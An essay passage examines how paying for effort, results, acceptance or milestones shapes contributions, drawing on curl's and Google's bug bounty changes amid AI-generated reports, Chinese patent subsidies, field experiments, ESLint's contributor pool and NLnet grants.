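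From October 26, curl asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. The maintainers hoped outsiders would help judge the reports and write the repairs. They accepted that attackers would also learn of these flaws sooner, and kept the private route for serious ones. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so the change affected most of the queue. Curl also began to treat more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, which need no advisory. It couldn't dismiss all minor vulnerabilities, because a researcher can appeal to the international programme that catalogues them, and someone else would then issue the advisory.

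Shortly afterwards, curl joined a free Anthropic service that scans open-source code, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found nothing wrong with the code in three cases. The remaining claim was also wrong, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Some of the other suggested repairs were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the solution. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote.

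Nobody stood to earn a bounty from this scan, which curl had requested. The maintainers still had 41 real problems to deal with, most of which no user had ever run into. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as in the nearly seven years its bounty ran.

### The Internet Bug Bounty and Node.js

The Internet Bug Bounty tried to pay for both finding and repairing flaws. Companies that depended on open-source software financed it. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* puts its total awards at more than $1.5 million. For each confirmed and repaired flaw, the finder received 80% of the award and the project 20%. HackerOne justified the project's share by calling repair a thankless task done by overworked volunteers.

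The split did not depend on how much work the project did. On a $1,000 award, the project would get $200 whether the repair took ten minutes or a month. It would get nothing for the reports it rejected, or for duplicates, since the fund paid only the first person to report a flaw. At curl's 2025 confirmation rate, a project would spend at least 30 hours assessing reports for every $200 it received, which is less than $7 an hour before counting time spent on the repair.

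On March 27, 2026, HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to the fund. It said that AI-assisted research was uncovering flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them, and that it needed time to reconsider the incentives. This complaint was different from curl's in January. HackerOne was worried about an excess of real findings, so checking more strictly whether reports were true wouldn't have helped.

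Dividing the fund's awards equally between researchers and projects might have helped, because projects would have had more money for repairs and researchers less reason to look for minor flaws. But projects received their share only after the repair, and the amount depended on what strangers happened to find. A maintainer can't easily give up other paid work for such an unpredictable income. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts instead, because a steady income would let the project pay more developers.

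HackerOne had said that submissions already under way would be reviewed and paid "without disruption". In May, it cut the fund's payouts, and researchers complained that the cuts applied to work they had already submitted. When GitHub restructured its own bounty that summer, it applied the new terms only to reports made on or after July 27 and honoured the old terms for reports already in the queue (GitHub, 2026).

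The risk of a price change matters most in schemes that pay late. A researcher for the Internet Bug Bounty did the work first, then waited for volunteers to repair the flaw and for HackerOne to hold its monthly payment meeting. The award could change at any time until then. Suppose finding a flaw takes $600 worth of effort and has a 60% chance of earning the award, so the researcher needs an award of at least $1,000 to break even. If they think there is a 50% chance that the award will be halved before they are paid, they need an offer of about $1,333. Someone who sends careless reports has done almost no work in advance, so they have less to lose from the same risk. An organiser who delays payment without fixing the award therefore drives away careful researchers first.

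The pause also stopped rewards at projects that had no part in the decision. Node.js, which lets programmers run JavaScript outside a web browser, had offered bounties through the fund since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteer-run project had no budget to replace the bounties. The project promised to handle reports as before and to consider restoring rewards if it found a sponsor.

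Node.js kept taking reports on HackerOne after it paused its bounty, so it changed the payment without changing the platform. Its counts of valid and invalid reports before and after the pause would therefore be a better test of a bounty's effect than curl's. Improvements in AI tools would still complicate the comparison unless it included a similar project that kept its bounty throughout.

### Google's pause

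Google had more money than Node.js but still ran short of time to review reports. Since August 2022, its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program had paid for reports of flaws in code it publishes, such as the programming language Go. Awards ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to the program in March 2026, and on October 1 it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the products themselves.

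Google said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were invalid. A ban on AI-generated reports had evidently not kept them out, perhaps because a reviewer often can't be sure how someone wrote a report, and the best reports now use AI too. The pause doesn't affect reports already submitted or reports about Google's software supply chain (the tools and outside components that go into its products). Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, adds that Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and pointed researchers to its other bounties and to Patch Rewards, which pays for security improvements to open-source code.

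Curl's maintainers were saying at almost the same time that slop had practically disappeared. People hoping for easy money may have moved to Google because it was still paying and curl wasn't. That would fit the theory, but the two organisations may also be counting differently. About 85% of the reports curl received in April weren't vulnerabilities, and a programme that pays only for vulnerabilities could fairly call that a vast majority of invalid submissions. Curl values many of them because they reveal ordinary bugs. Google hasn't said whether its invalid reports were fabrications, harmless bugs or a mixture.

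Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties across its programmes in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes how Google raised the top reward for Android flaws that AI has trouble finding and lowered its standard rewards for the Chrome browser, where AI had made long, low-value reports easy to write. Google also began to give extra consideration to reports that suggested a repair.

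### Which payments help with which problem

Invalid reports and unrepaired flaws both produce a long queue, and an organiser who looks only at its length may choose the wrong remedy. If most reports are invalid, the project needs a way to discourage them or reject them faster. If most are valid, that won't help much, because the project is short of people to repair the flaws.

| Payment rule | Invalid reports | Valid reports that outrun repair |
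|---|---|---|
| Pay the finder on confirmation | Deters them only if a report costs enough to produce | Encourages more findings |
| Pay the finder after someone else's repair | Deters few more than paying on confirmation | Adds no repair work |
| Pay nothing | Removes the cash motive | Leaves public credit and other motives |
| Pay only for severe flaws | Removes the reward for trivial claims, but encourages exaggeration | Reduces the reward for finding minor flaws |
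| Pay for an accepted repair | Earns nothing for a report alone | Adds repair work, which maintainers must review |
| Pay maintainers to assess and repair | Covers the time they take | Adds people or hours |

An organiser can discourage invalid reports by charging an entry fee, restricting submissions to people with a good record, or asking for evidence that takes little time to check. In a guide for researchers, Stenberg (2026) asks for a short explanation in the reporter's own words and a *reproducer*, a small program that sets off the flaw. AI tools now write good reproducers, so asking for one no longer keeps many people out, but it does save the reviewer from having to reconstruct the fault from hundreds of lines of text. The reviewer must still decide whether the behaviour it demonstrates is dangerous or merely odd.

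A bounty paid only for severe flaws would have suited curl's later situation better than its earlier one. Nearly all of its 2026 vulnerabilities were of low or medium severity, so very few would have earned a reward. But reporters would have had a strong reason to exaggerate severity. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem, and AI tools are also poor at judging severity.

When a project receives valid reports faster than it can repair the flaws, the effect of a bounty depends on who is paid and for what. Suppose the calendar project confirms six flaws a week and can repair four. Its backlog grows by two a week, or by five if a larger bounty raises findings to nine. Making finders wait for their money doesn't increase repairs unless the finders can help with them. Paying for accepted repairs gives them a reason to help. Stenberg also asks reporters to include a patch,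 and says one that gets 80% of the way there is still valuable.

Someone has to review those patches, so the gain depends on how much checking they need. If a maintainer takes four hours to write a repair and one hour to check a good one, sixteen hours a week is enough to write four repairs or check sixteen from researchers. If most of the researchers' patches are poor and each takes three hours to check, the same time covers only five, perhaps two of them usable. The project would then be better off paying its own maintainers to write the repairs.

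## What experiments show about paying for effort and paying for results

Hacktoberfest and curl changed their rewards while other things were also changing, so it is hard to tell how much the stage at which contributors are paid matters. Researchers have found cleaner comparisons outside software. Chinese provinces paid for patents at different stages, and an Indian technology company randomly chose which teams to reward for approved ideas. Economists have also run trials paying school pupils and maternity clinics, some for effort and some for results.

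### Patents paid for on filing and on grant

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. Anyone can apply, and a patent office examiner accepts or rejects the application. In China in the 2000s, an *invention patent*, the only kind that went through a full examination, cost 950 yuan to file, plus about 3,000 yuan for an attorney. The applicant had up to three years to request the examination, which cost another 2,500 yuan. Applicants who had lost faith in the invention by then could let the application lapse and save the examination fee. On average, the office granted a patent almost four years after filing.

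Shanghai began to subsidise patents in 1999, and nearly every province had followed by 2007. Dang and Motohashi (2015), in *Patent statistics*, sorted the schemes by when they paid. By 2008, 25 provinces covered some or all of the filing fee, 16 contributed to the examination fee and 18 paid a reward once the office granted the patent. Many did more than one of these. Beijing, for example, paid towards both fees but gave no reward on grant, while Anhui paid only on grant. Applicants kept the fee subsidies even if the examiner rejected the application.

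To compare the schemes, Dang and Motohashi followed 60,244 applications that 12,197 companies filed between 1998 and 2008, and checked which became patents within four years. They left out the twelve largest applicants, including the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, whose many strong patents could have made their home province's subsidies look better than they were.

Filing subsidies lowered the success rate of patent applications, while rewards for granted patents raised it. The estimates imply that an application with a 50% chance of success without any subsidy would have about a 38% chance in a province that paid the whole filing fee, and about a 59% chance in one that paid at least 2,000 yuan for a granted patent. With the filing fee covered, companies applied to patent inventions that examiners were likely to reject, or that the companies later thought not worth examining.

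When a subsidy paid the examination fee, the chance of approval rose slightly, to about 53%. With no fee to give them a reason to reconsider, companies requested examinations for weak applications that they would otherwise have dropped. Some of these were approved, which accounts for the increase, but examiners had to read all of them.

Grant rewards also increased the number of applications. In a separate sample of 1,419 companies that reported their research spending, a reward of 2,000 yuan or more had a larger estimated effect on applications than full subsidies for both fees, even though applicants had to wait years for it. These were mostly large companies, which could wait for the money, and some of the rewards were worth more than the two fees combined. Dang and Motohashi's manuscript estimated that all the subsidies together increased applications by 23% and granted patents by 26%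 in 2008. The published version reports an increase of more than 30% in patent counts.

An invention can be granted a patent if it is new and not obvious, even if it is worth nothing. A company can make a patent easier to obtain by narrowing its *claims*, the sentences that define what the patent covers. A claim to a lamp with a sensor covers more products than a claim to a lamp with a sensor, a brass hinge and a timer, but an examiner is less likely to find that somebody has already invented the second lamp. Dang and Motohashi counted the nouns in each patent's main claim, reasoning that every added element narrows it. They concluded that rewards for granted patents led companies to file narrower claims.

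The evidence for that conclusion is weak, much weaker than the evidence for the finding about filing subsidies. Across the full sample, a large grant reward went with about 2% more nouns, which was significant only at the 10% level. Private Chinese companies were the group whose success rate rose with grant rewards, but their claims did not become clearly narrower. The effect was large only for foreign-funded companies, at about 19% more nouns, and their success rate hardly changed with the rewards.

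Even that finding comes from provinces that chose their own schemes. Richer provinces were more likely to pay at the application stage, and they may have differed in other ways that affect patents. The comparison is not an experiment, though it is more believable because a province's earlier patenting did not predict which scheme it chose.

*The Effects of Pro-Innovation Policies* uses patents from 1985 to 2009 and the different dates on which provinces adopted their policies. It finds that patent rewards and subsidies both increased research, but raised the numbers of high-quality and low-quality patents almost indiscriminately.

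InnoCom, a national tax programme, lowered income tax from 25% to 15% for companies that qualified as high-tech, and one of the requirements was to own intellectual property. A company could therefore buy a patent it had no use for just to qualify. *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies* estimates that the programme cut the revenue that patents could generate by 0.53 billion yuan a year, about 42% of the total before the subsidy. This estimate comes from an economic model fitted to patent data, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

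### China's order to stop paying

In January 2021 China's patent office, CNIPA, ordered local governments to end all subsidies for patent applications by June. The *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration on More Strictly Regulating* (2021) says that some of them "blindly pursue quantitative indicators". Until 2025 they could still pay up to half of the official fees for granted invention patents. They were to shift their support towards putting patents to use. According to China Daily's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022), a later notice required them to cut the remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year.

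Not everyone complied. In November 2021 the city of Sanya announced new subsidies of up to 5,000 yuan for each domestic invention patent granted, the National Law Review reported. In January 2026 a deputy director of CNIPA said the office was still working towards eliminating subsidies completely, according to the National Law Review's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026).

China IPR's *CNIPA's Notice on Cancelling Patent Subsidies* (2021) predicted some of this. CNIPA addressed the order to provincial patent offices and its own departments, and may have had no power to bind other agencies. Patents also brought other benefits, including lower taxes, residency permits and shorter prison sentences. Several earlier subsidy cuts had not greatly reduced applications, possibly because officials still used patents to evaluate companies.

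CNIPA also targeted applications that it considered irregular, such as groups of near-identical filings. It identified 815,000 in 2021, and applicants withdrew 93.1% of those in the first three batches (National Law Review's *Chinese Patent Office* (2021)). People who had invested in a real invention would presumably have resisted more. In 2024 the office still found 597,000, about a tenth of that year's applications.

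The number of patents eventually fell, mostly among *utility models*, a cheaper kind of patent for small practical improvements. National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026) reports that grants of utility models fell by 25% in 2023, 4% in 2024 and 27% in 2025. Invention patents rose by 13.5% in 2024 and then fell by 7% in 2025. But the end of the subsidies is only one possible cause. *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents* explains that examiners began to reject utility models that plainly lacked inventiveness under rules that took effect in January 2024. The campaign against irregular applications also continued throughout this period.

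### Rewards for employees' approved ideas

*A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas*, by Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth, has the advantage of random assignment. HCL Technologies, an Indian company that provides software and business services to other firms, already had a website where employees could suggest improvements. It chose 19 teams with a total of more than 11,000 employees and randomly assigned some of the teams to a reward scheme that ran for 13 months from June 2010. The other teams carried on as before and didn't know about the experiment.

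Employees earned nothing for submitting an idea. If their client approved it, each author received points worth about 2.2% of a junior employee's monthly take-home pay, to spend on goods such as phones. They could earn a further 40% or so if the client gave the idea its top rating after the company put it into practice. A supervisor helped improve each idea within three days, and a panel of executives then reviewed it, usually without knowing who wrote it.

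The rewards improved the quality of the ideas but didn't change their total number. The chance that HCL shared an idea with the client rose by 19 to 21 percentage points more than in the other teams, and the chance that it accepted an idea for implementation rose by 15 to 18 points more. More employees took part, but each submitted about 0.26 fewer ideas over the 13 months. People who had suggested ideas before the rewards began did not lose interest, so there was no sign that payment had reduced their enjoyment of the work.

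Gibbs and colleagues estimate that the share of potential contributors grew by almost 18 percentage points. In their statistical model, potential contributors are people willing and able to submit an idea, including those who never had one. The share who submitted something fell in both groups, but less steeply in the teams with rewards. Some of the fall probably reflects better records of non-contributors in the later period.

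The result for implementation also depends on the analysis. In simple team averages, the share of reviewed ideas that the company accepted rose from 41% to 52% with rewards and from 64% to 71% without them, so the gain was only about three points larger with rewards. The larger estimates adjust for differences between the teams, their members and their projects. For ideas shared with clients, the simple averages give a gain of about 22 points, close to the adjusted figure. But the reward was most closely tied to this measure, and some employees may have turned to client-related ideas without having better ones. Estimated profits per idea also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant.

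When HCL ended the rewards, participation stayed higher, but the improvement in quality disappeared. People seem to have kept the habit of making suggestions but stopped doing the extra work to make each one convincing.

The experiment compared rewarding ideas on approval with giving no reward. No team was paid for every submission, though Gibbs and colleagues expected that this would have brought more ideas, but of lower quality. HCL's own comparison had suggested that the approval reward didn't work, but it introduced the reward across the company after seeing Gibbs and colleagues' analysis. It then added points for submitting an idea, because it wanted more people to take part and more ideas as well as better ones.

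### Paying pupils to read and paying them for scores

In economics, an *input* is something that goes into producing a result, such as an hour of study. A proposal can be an input too, but many other inputs are harder to fake.

The economist Roland Fryer compared rewards for inputs and results in more than 200 city schools in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2011). In Dallas, schools paid seven- and eight-year-olds $2 for each book they read if they passed a short computer quiz on it. In New York, pupils earned money for their scores on several tests, up to $250 a year for fourth-graders and $500 for seventh-graders. In Chicago, ninth-graders could earn up to $2,000 a year for good grades. In each city, Fryer randomly chose which participating schools would offer the money.

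None of the three schemes produced a statistically significant improvement in average achievement. The only clear gain was in reading, among English-speaking pupils in Dallas. The Dallas scheme was also by far the cheapest, and paid the average child about $14 for the year.

In a 2010 working paper that included a fourth trial in Washington, Fryer concluded that paying for inputs raised achievement while paying for results did not. He was more cautious in the later article, acknowledging that the trials may have been too small to detect gains that would have justified the money. The trials also differed in city, students' ages and the sums paid, so a difference between Dallas and New York may not be due to what the schools rewarded.

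One of Fryer's explanations, still persuasive, is that a reward for better scores can't do much for pupils who don't know how to get them. Pupils in New York were excited about the money, but seemed less sure how to earn it than pupils in Dallas, who knew exactly what to do. When interviewers asked the New York pupils how they could earn more, they talked about reading the questions more carefully and rarely mentioned studying harder or asking a teacher for help.

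Rewards for inputs can also draw effort away from unrewarded work. When Fryer and Richard Holden later ran a trial in Houston that paid for progress in maths homework, pupils' maths scores went up and their reading scores went down. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem for teachers, and it can arise even when the measured task is an input.

### Maternity care in rural India

Mohanan and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (2021). They recruited private maternity providers in the Indian state of Karnataka and randomly offered each one of two contracts or none. The input contract paid providers for following recommended practices during pregnancy, birth and the days afterwards. The outcome contract paid them when fewer mothers and babies suffered serious complications, such as heavy bleeding after birth. The researchers interviewed mothers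 about their care and health, so providers couldn't earn more by improving their paperwork.

Both contracts reduced heavy bleeding, the world's largest cause of maternal death, by roughly a fifth. Under the input contract, providers did about equally well regardless of their qualifications. Under the outcome contract, those with advanced qualifications did better than the others and tried new ways of preventing complications. This makes sense because a list of approved practices is most useful to someone who would not have known them, while a skilled doctor may know a better approach.

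The comparison between more and less qualified providers involved small groups, so it is suggestive at best. The main result is more reliable, and it suggests that an organiser who can check inputs this thoroughly may lose little by paying for them, at least where experts already know which practices work. In software projects, experts often don't know this.

### Luck, and who can afford it

Paying for results also makes people's pay depend partly on luck. If a clinic has 50 births in a contract period and each mother has a 30% chance of heavy bleeding, it should expect 15 cases, but chance alone will often move the number up or down by three. Better care that prevents a fifth of cases would also lower the expected number by three. Chance could therefore easily hide a real improvement, or make a clinic that put in little effort look successful.

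An organiser who pays many contributors can average out such luck, but a contributor who depends on a single payment will want extra money for taking the risk. Suppose the calendar project needs someone to spend a month on a difficult repair that has a 50% chance of working. The contributor could earn $400 elsewhere for the same effort. If the organiser can see that they are doing the work, the organiser can pay them $400 for it.

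How much would it have to offer if it paid only for a successful repair? A common way to model caution is to let the value of having a given amount of money be its square root, so that going from nothing to $100 is worth as much as going from $100 to $400. For someone with no savings, the reward R must satisfy

½√R = √400,

which gives R = $1,600. The project would pay $800 on average, twice what the work would cost if it paid for effort. For someone with $10,000 in savings, the condition is

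½√(10,000 + R) + ½√10,000 = √10,400,

and R is only about $808, or $404 on average.

An offer of $1,000 for a successful repair would attract a contributor with savings and deter one without, even if the poorer one is the better programmer. Paying for results would then select people who could afford to go unpaid, though an organiser might mistake them for the most confident. HCL's employees had little to fear because they received their salaries whether or not a client liked their ideas.

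Waiting has a similar effect. If someone short of money values $120 next year the same as $100 today, a $100 reward four years away is worth about $48 to them. The wait would have mattered much more to a small company that had to find the money for a patent application than to the large companies in Dang and Motohashi's research-spending sample. Paying part of the reward early is an obvious compromise.

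### Room to fail

Paying for results can discourage people from trying riskier work, even when that work is worth more on average. Suppose a fault in a project's calendar keeps coming back. A contributor can write a patch that has an 80% chance of working and is worth $200 to the project if it does, or spend the same time looking for the underlying cause, with a 30% chance of finding a repair worth $1,000. On average, the patch is worth $160 to the project and the search is worth $300. But if the project pays $100 for any repair that works, the contributor can expect to earn $80 from the patch and only $30 from the search.

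Paying contributors in proportion to the value of each repair would remove the penalty for spending time searching for valuable repairs, if the maintainers could tell how valuable each one was. Paying a fixed amount for contributors' time also removes the penalty, but gives them no particular reason to search well.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso tested a third possibility, paying only for later results. Participants in their laboratory experiment ran a simulated lemonade stand and could keep the previous owner's strategy or try others. Those paid a share of the profits from every round tended to stay close to the known strategy. Participants whose share came only from the later rounds explored more and were more likely to find the best location.

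The successful contract in that experiment still paid for results, but only later ones. The experiment therefore supports waiting to judge results more than it supports paying people whatever happens. The argument also depends on the same person staying long enough to benefit from what they learned, so it doesn't apply to someone who sends one pull request and leaves.

### Which inputs were worth paying for

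The pupils in Dallas and the clinics in Karnataka earned money for inputs that were hard to fake and plausibly led to the result. Filing a patent and opening a pull request are also inputs, but they have neither advantage.

| What earned the money | Could people fake it? | Did it lead to the result? | How hard was it to check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a book and passing a quiz (Dallas) | With difficulty, for a young child | Reading is practice for reading | Easy, because a computer marked the quiz | Clear gains only for English speakers |
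| Following recommended maternity care (Karnataka) | With difficulty, because mothers described their care | Experts knew that the practices prevented bleeding | Hard, because someone had to interview mothers | About a fifth less heavy bleeding |
| Filing a patent application (China) | Easily | Only if the invention was new and useful | Easy to count, slow to examine | More applications and a lower success rate |
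| Opening a pull request (Hacktoberfest before October 2020) | Easily | Only if the change was useful | Easy to count, slow to review | A flood of spam |

The quiz in Dallas checked what the school was paying for, whereas a count of proposals confirms only that they exist. In Karnataka, the checking was expensive but worthwhile, partly because the care mattered so much. A volunteer project could seldom afford similar checks.

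An input can also stop being worth paying for. A child who wants the $2 can now ask a chatbot for a summary and might pass a simple quiz without opening the book, so a school repeating the Dallas scheme would probably have to supervise the reading. The link between the input and the result can weaken too. If a recommended practice turns out to be wrong, providers on an input contract will keep following it as long as they are paid to.

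Paying for results was worthwhile where contributors knew how to improve them, could bear the risk and didn't have to wait too long. HCL met all three conditions. Its employees knew their clients, had salaries and supervisors to help them, and got a first decision within weeks. The New York pupils didn't know how to improve their results.

The calendar project can reasonably pay a programmer it knows to spend a month looking for a fault that may never turn up, because the maintainers can follow the work and will recognise an honest failure. If it made the same offer to everyone on the internet, it could not tell who had searched for a month and who had spent an afternoon making up a plausible account of the search.

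## Paying on acceptance and in stages

An organiser who can't see how strangers spend their time can still judge what they hand in. The maintainers of ESLint, an open-source tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript code, took this approach with outside contributors. In 2022 the project paid its team members $50 or $80 an hour, depending on their role. It didn't offer outsiders an hourly rate. Zakas (2022) explained in *Paying contributors, sponsoring projects, and more* that trusting strangers to report their own hours was "too easy to exploit". Instead, the project paid outsiders for work that the maintainers had already judged useful. Other organisers split a large job into stages and pay for each one on delivery, and some pay part of the money in advance.

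### What a reviewer adds and what the review costs

Paying on acceptance makes the reward depend on a maintainer's judgement rather than on a count of proposals. A maintainer can see that nobody needs a change, that it fixes the wrong thing, or that it will be a nuisance to maintain.

Reviewers spend most of their time judging work that earns nothing. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source projects for a few months. In 2026, it received 23,371 proposals from 15,245 people, according to Google's *The Journey Begins* (2026), and accepted 1,141 contributors, about one for every twenty proposals. If each proposal took fifteen minutes to read, the 184 participating organisations would have spent an average of about 32 hours each on reading. Many open-source projects have no reliable funding for upkeep, according to Zorz's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*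 (2026).

Money also gives people a reason to argue with the reviewer. Suppose the calendar project pays $100 for an accepted repair, and a contributor thinks an hour of pleading would raise the chance of acceptance from 0.2 to 0.5. That hour is worth $30 on average to the contributor, but the maintainer has to spend the same hour replying and gets nothing for it.

A flat payment per acceptance rewards contributors for splitting their work, too. At $100 per acceptance, someone who corrects three lines in three pull requests instead of one collects $300 instead of $100, and the maintainers do three reviews. Contributors can also look for a friendly reviewer, or become one, as people did with fake repositories during Hacktoberfest. An organiser can make that harder by deciding in advance whose acceptance counts.

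### ESLint's contributor pool

ESLint first set aside $1,000 a month for outside contributors and later changed this to 10% of its monthly income. Under the 2022 plan, the project's steering committee looked back over each month's outside contributions and gave at least $100 to everyone who had made a non-trivial one, which could include writing documentation or answering other users' questions. Nobody had to apply, and the committee emailed recipients to tell them how to collect their money.

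These rules avoided some of the usual problems. The minimum payment was per person per month, so splitting a repair into five pull requests didn't increase it. Most first-time contributors had never heard of the pool, so it can't have attracted them. It did bring some of them back, and a few eventually joined the team.

| Year | Paid to outside contributors |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $7,900 |
| 2023 | $4,500 |
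| 2024 | $14,100 |
| 2025 | $24,680 |

ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) puts the total for the four years at $51,180. With a $100 minimum, the 2022 payments covered at most 79 awards, or fewer than seven a month, which a committee can manage. The 2025 payments were about 12% of that year's income of $204,452 (ESLint, 2026).

The project ended the pool on November 13, 2026, for reasons other than cost. AI-generated pull requests had begun to arrive in larger numbers in 2025, and the team decided not to pay for them. ESLint's *ai policy* excludes payment for contributions created primarily by AI, whether from outsiders or team members. The maintainers were still happy to have the code, but the pool was meant to compensate people for taking the time to learn how ESLint works, and someone who types "fix this" into an AI tool hasn't done that.

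So they now had to decide whether a person or an AI had written it. They asked contributors to disclose their use of AI, and some did. Then they tried to detect it themselves, which became harder as the models improved. Outsiders commented on pull requests to insist that AI had written them, searched the monthly payment reports for suspects, and privately warned Zakas about particular accounts. Zakas wrote that all this "took the joy out of the contributor pool".

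The reviewers could tell whether a change was good, but they couldn't see how much effort had gone into it, and the payment depended on both. If ESLint had paid for every accepted change, however it was produced, reviewers would no longer have had to work out how each one was made. But ESLint would then have been paying only for code, when it also wanted contributors who would stay. It would also have rewarded anyone who could generate acceptable changes in bulk. The 75% rise in payments between 2024 and 2025 may already include some AI work that reviewers missed, although the project considered that year a success.

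ESLint has kept one rule that takes less work to apply. It considers AI-generated pull requests only for problems that the team has already marked as accepted, and closes the others without review. Maintainers therefore don't have to read a finished proposal to find out that they don't want it. The rule would not stop a flood of proposals for the same accepted problem.

### Google's payments for merged repairs

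Google's Patch Rewards program pays for security improvements to open-source projects, mostly ones that Google doesn't run. Google launched it in 2013, arguing that fixing a problem often takes more effort than finding it, according to ITPro's *Google launches open source bug bounty programme*.

A contributor first sends the improvement to the project's maintainers and works with them until they merge it. The contributor can apply to Google once the change has stayed in the code for a month without anyone reversing it. A panel at Google then decides whether to pay and how much. Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules* for 2025 set out this scale:

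| Kind of improvement | Most important projects | Other eligible projects |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated, and almost certain to prevent major flaws | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Moderately complex, with compelling benefits | $7,500 | $1,337 |
| Modest, or with speculative benefits | $2,000 | $500 |
| Small but still useful | $500 | $100 |

The maintainers decide whether the change belongs in their project, and Google decides whether to pay for it. A friendly maintainer therefore can't trigger a payment alone, and a fake repository wouldn't qualify because Google publishes a list of eligible projects. Core developers can claim rewards for their own patches, which would be risky if a merge alone guaranteed payment.

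Google also discourages splitting. It accepts no more than three patches a month from each person and asks people to combine small changes into one claim. The reward scale makes some splitting unprofitable, since three $500 patches earn less than one $2,000 patch. But anyone who could pass off a $15,000 improvement as three separate $7,500 ones would gain $7,500 unless the panel noticed.

The maintainers bear most of the burden. They review patches from people who may earn thousands of dollars if the patches are accepted, and they normally get nothing for it. If they reject a patch, Google refuses to take the contributor's side. When a patch has required a lot of work from the project's developers, the panel may give them part of the reward, but it decides this afterwards, and maintainers have no claim for work on patches that fail.

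Google also began to accept merged repairs as evidence in its bug bounty. In March 2026, it complained about reports that described imaginary flaws, or real mistakes in code the program could never reach (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). For its most important projects, it began to require stronger evidence of memory errors. Researchers could either reproduce the error with one of the project's existing automated tests or point to a repair that maintainers had already merged. Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in October anyway, but Patch Rewards still pay between $100 and $15,000 (Rudra, 2026, *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*).

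### Milestones at NLnet and Summer of Code

Patch Rewards suit work that someone can afford to finish before being paid. For longer projects, an organiser can use a *milestone payment*, which is part of the reward, paid when the contributor delivers an agreed stage.

NLnet, a Dutch foundation that distributes European Union money to open-source developers, pays for completed milestones and gives nothing at the start. NLnet's *Frequently Asked (and/or Anticipated) Questions* gives the range for a first grant as €5,000 to €50,000, with a limit of €500,000 per applicant over the life of the programme. The applicant divides the project into milestones, agrees a sum for each with NLnet, and requests the money for a milestone once it is done. NLnet's staff check the delivery and try to run the code. Developers can't claim for a task they don't complete, but NLnet imposes no penalty and lets them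 change the plan during the project.

Payment stages can be small. Six months into its grant, the team behind Ma Dada, a French website that helps people obtain official documents, listed each milestone in *Requests for payment on the NLnet funding* with a link to the logged task, the result, the time spent and the sum it wanted. For one task, updating the site's information from an official directory, the team requested €800 for two of the four planned days of work.

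Paying in stages considerably reduces the contributor's risk. Suppose a €20,000 project has four equal stages, each with an 80% chance of success if the previous one worked. A contributor paid only at the end has a 41% chance of getting the money, for an average of about €8,200. With €5,000 paid for each completed stage, the average is about €11,800. The extra €3,600 goes to projects that stop partway, so the organiser pays for many early stages of projects that are never finished. This is a good use of money only if those stages are useful by themselves. NLnet prefers clear, self-contained deliverables, which makes this more likely.

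Summer of Code uses two larger stages. Projects take roughly 90, 175 or 350 hours, and Google's *how gsoc works* describes one payment after a midterm evaluation and another after the final one. A mentor from the open-source project decides whether the contributor passes each evaluation. A contributor who fails the midterm leaves the programme before the first payment, and one who fails at the end misses the second. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that contributors who pass are paid even if the project never uses their code. This fits the programme's aim of bringing new people into open source, since beginners can learn a great deal from writing code that is never used.

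Mentors can judge effort better than a stranger could because they have worked with the contributor for weeks, but this familiarity also makes it harder for them to fail someone. Google's *GSoC 2025 Mentor and Org Admin Email Archive* (2025) tells mentors to judge only completed work, not what the contributor might do later. It distinguishes contributors who have fallen behind, whom a mentor can help, from those who have put in perhaps 20 hours over six weeks of a 350-hour project.

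If an organisation misses one of these evaluations, Google withholds its $500 payment for that project and bars the mentor from the programme's annual meeting. This gets the forms filled in, but a mentor can avoid the penalty by passing everybody on time without reading the code. Stack Exchange's badges for completed reviews had the same weakness.

### When the milestone is a document

A milestone can become another proxy if a contributor can reach it without getting closer to the result. Suppose the calendar project offers $2,000 for new time-zone code, split into $600 for a design document, $200 for a planning meeting, $400 for a progress report and $800 for the code. A contributor can collect $1,200 without writing any code. AI tools can draft the document and the report for almost nothing, so the offer may most attract people who never intend to reach the last stage.

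Project Catalyst, which funds work on the cryptocurrency network Cardano, released its first payment after onboarding. Its *How Milestone payments work* lists three requirements: an identity check called "proof of life", a test transaction and an agreed statement of milestones. Catalyst then paid 80% of each milestone's budget in instalments before completion and the remaining 20% on completion. It paid for the final milestone entirely at the end. For an earlier two-month milestone worth $10,000, a team would receive two payments of $4,000 and then $2,000. A team that took the instalments and stopped would give up only the last $2,000 of that milestone's budget, unless Catalyst could recover the instalments.

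Even a sensible evaluation can have this problem. Google suggests that Summer of Code mentors consider how many commits a contributor has made, the quality of the code, and how well the person communicates. A contributor can raise the number of commits by saving work more often. The mentor has other evidence, but the number is the easiest part to check when time is short.

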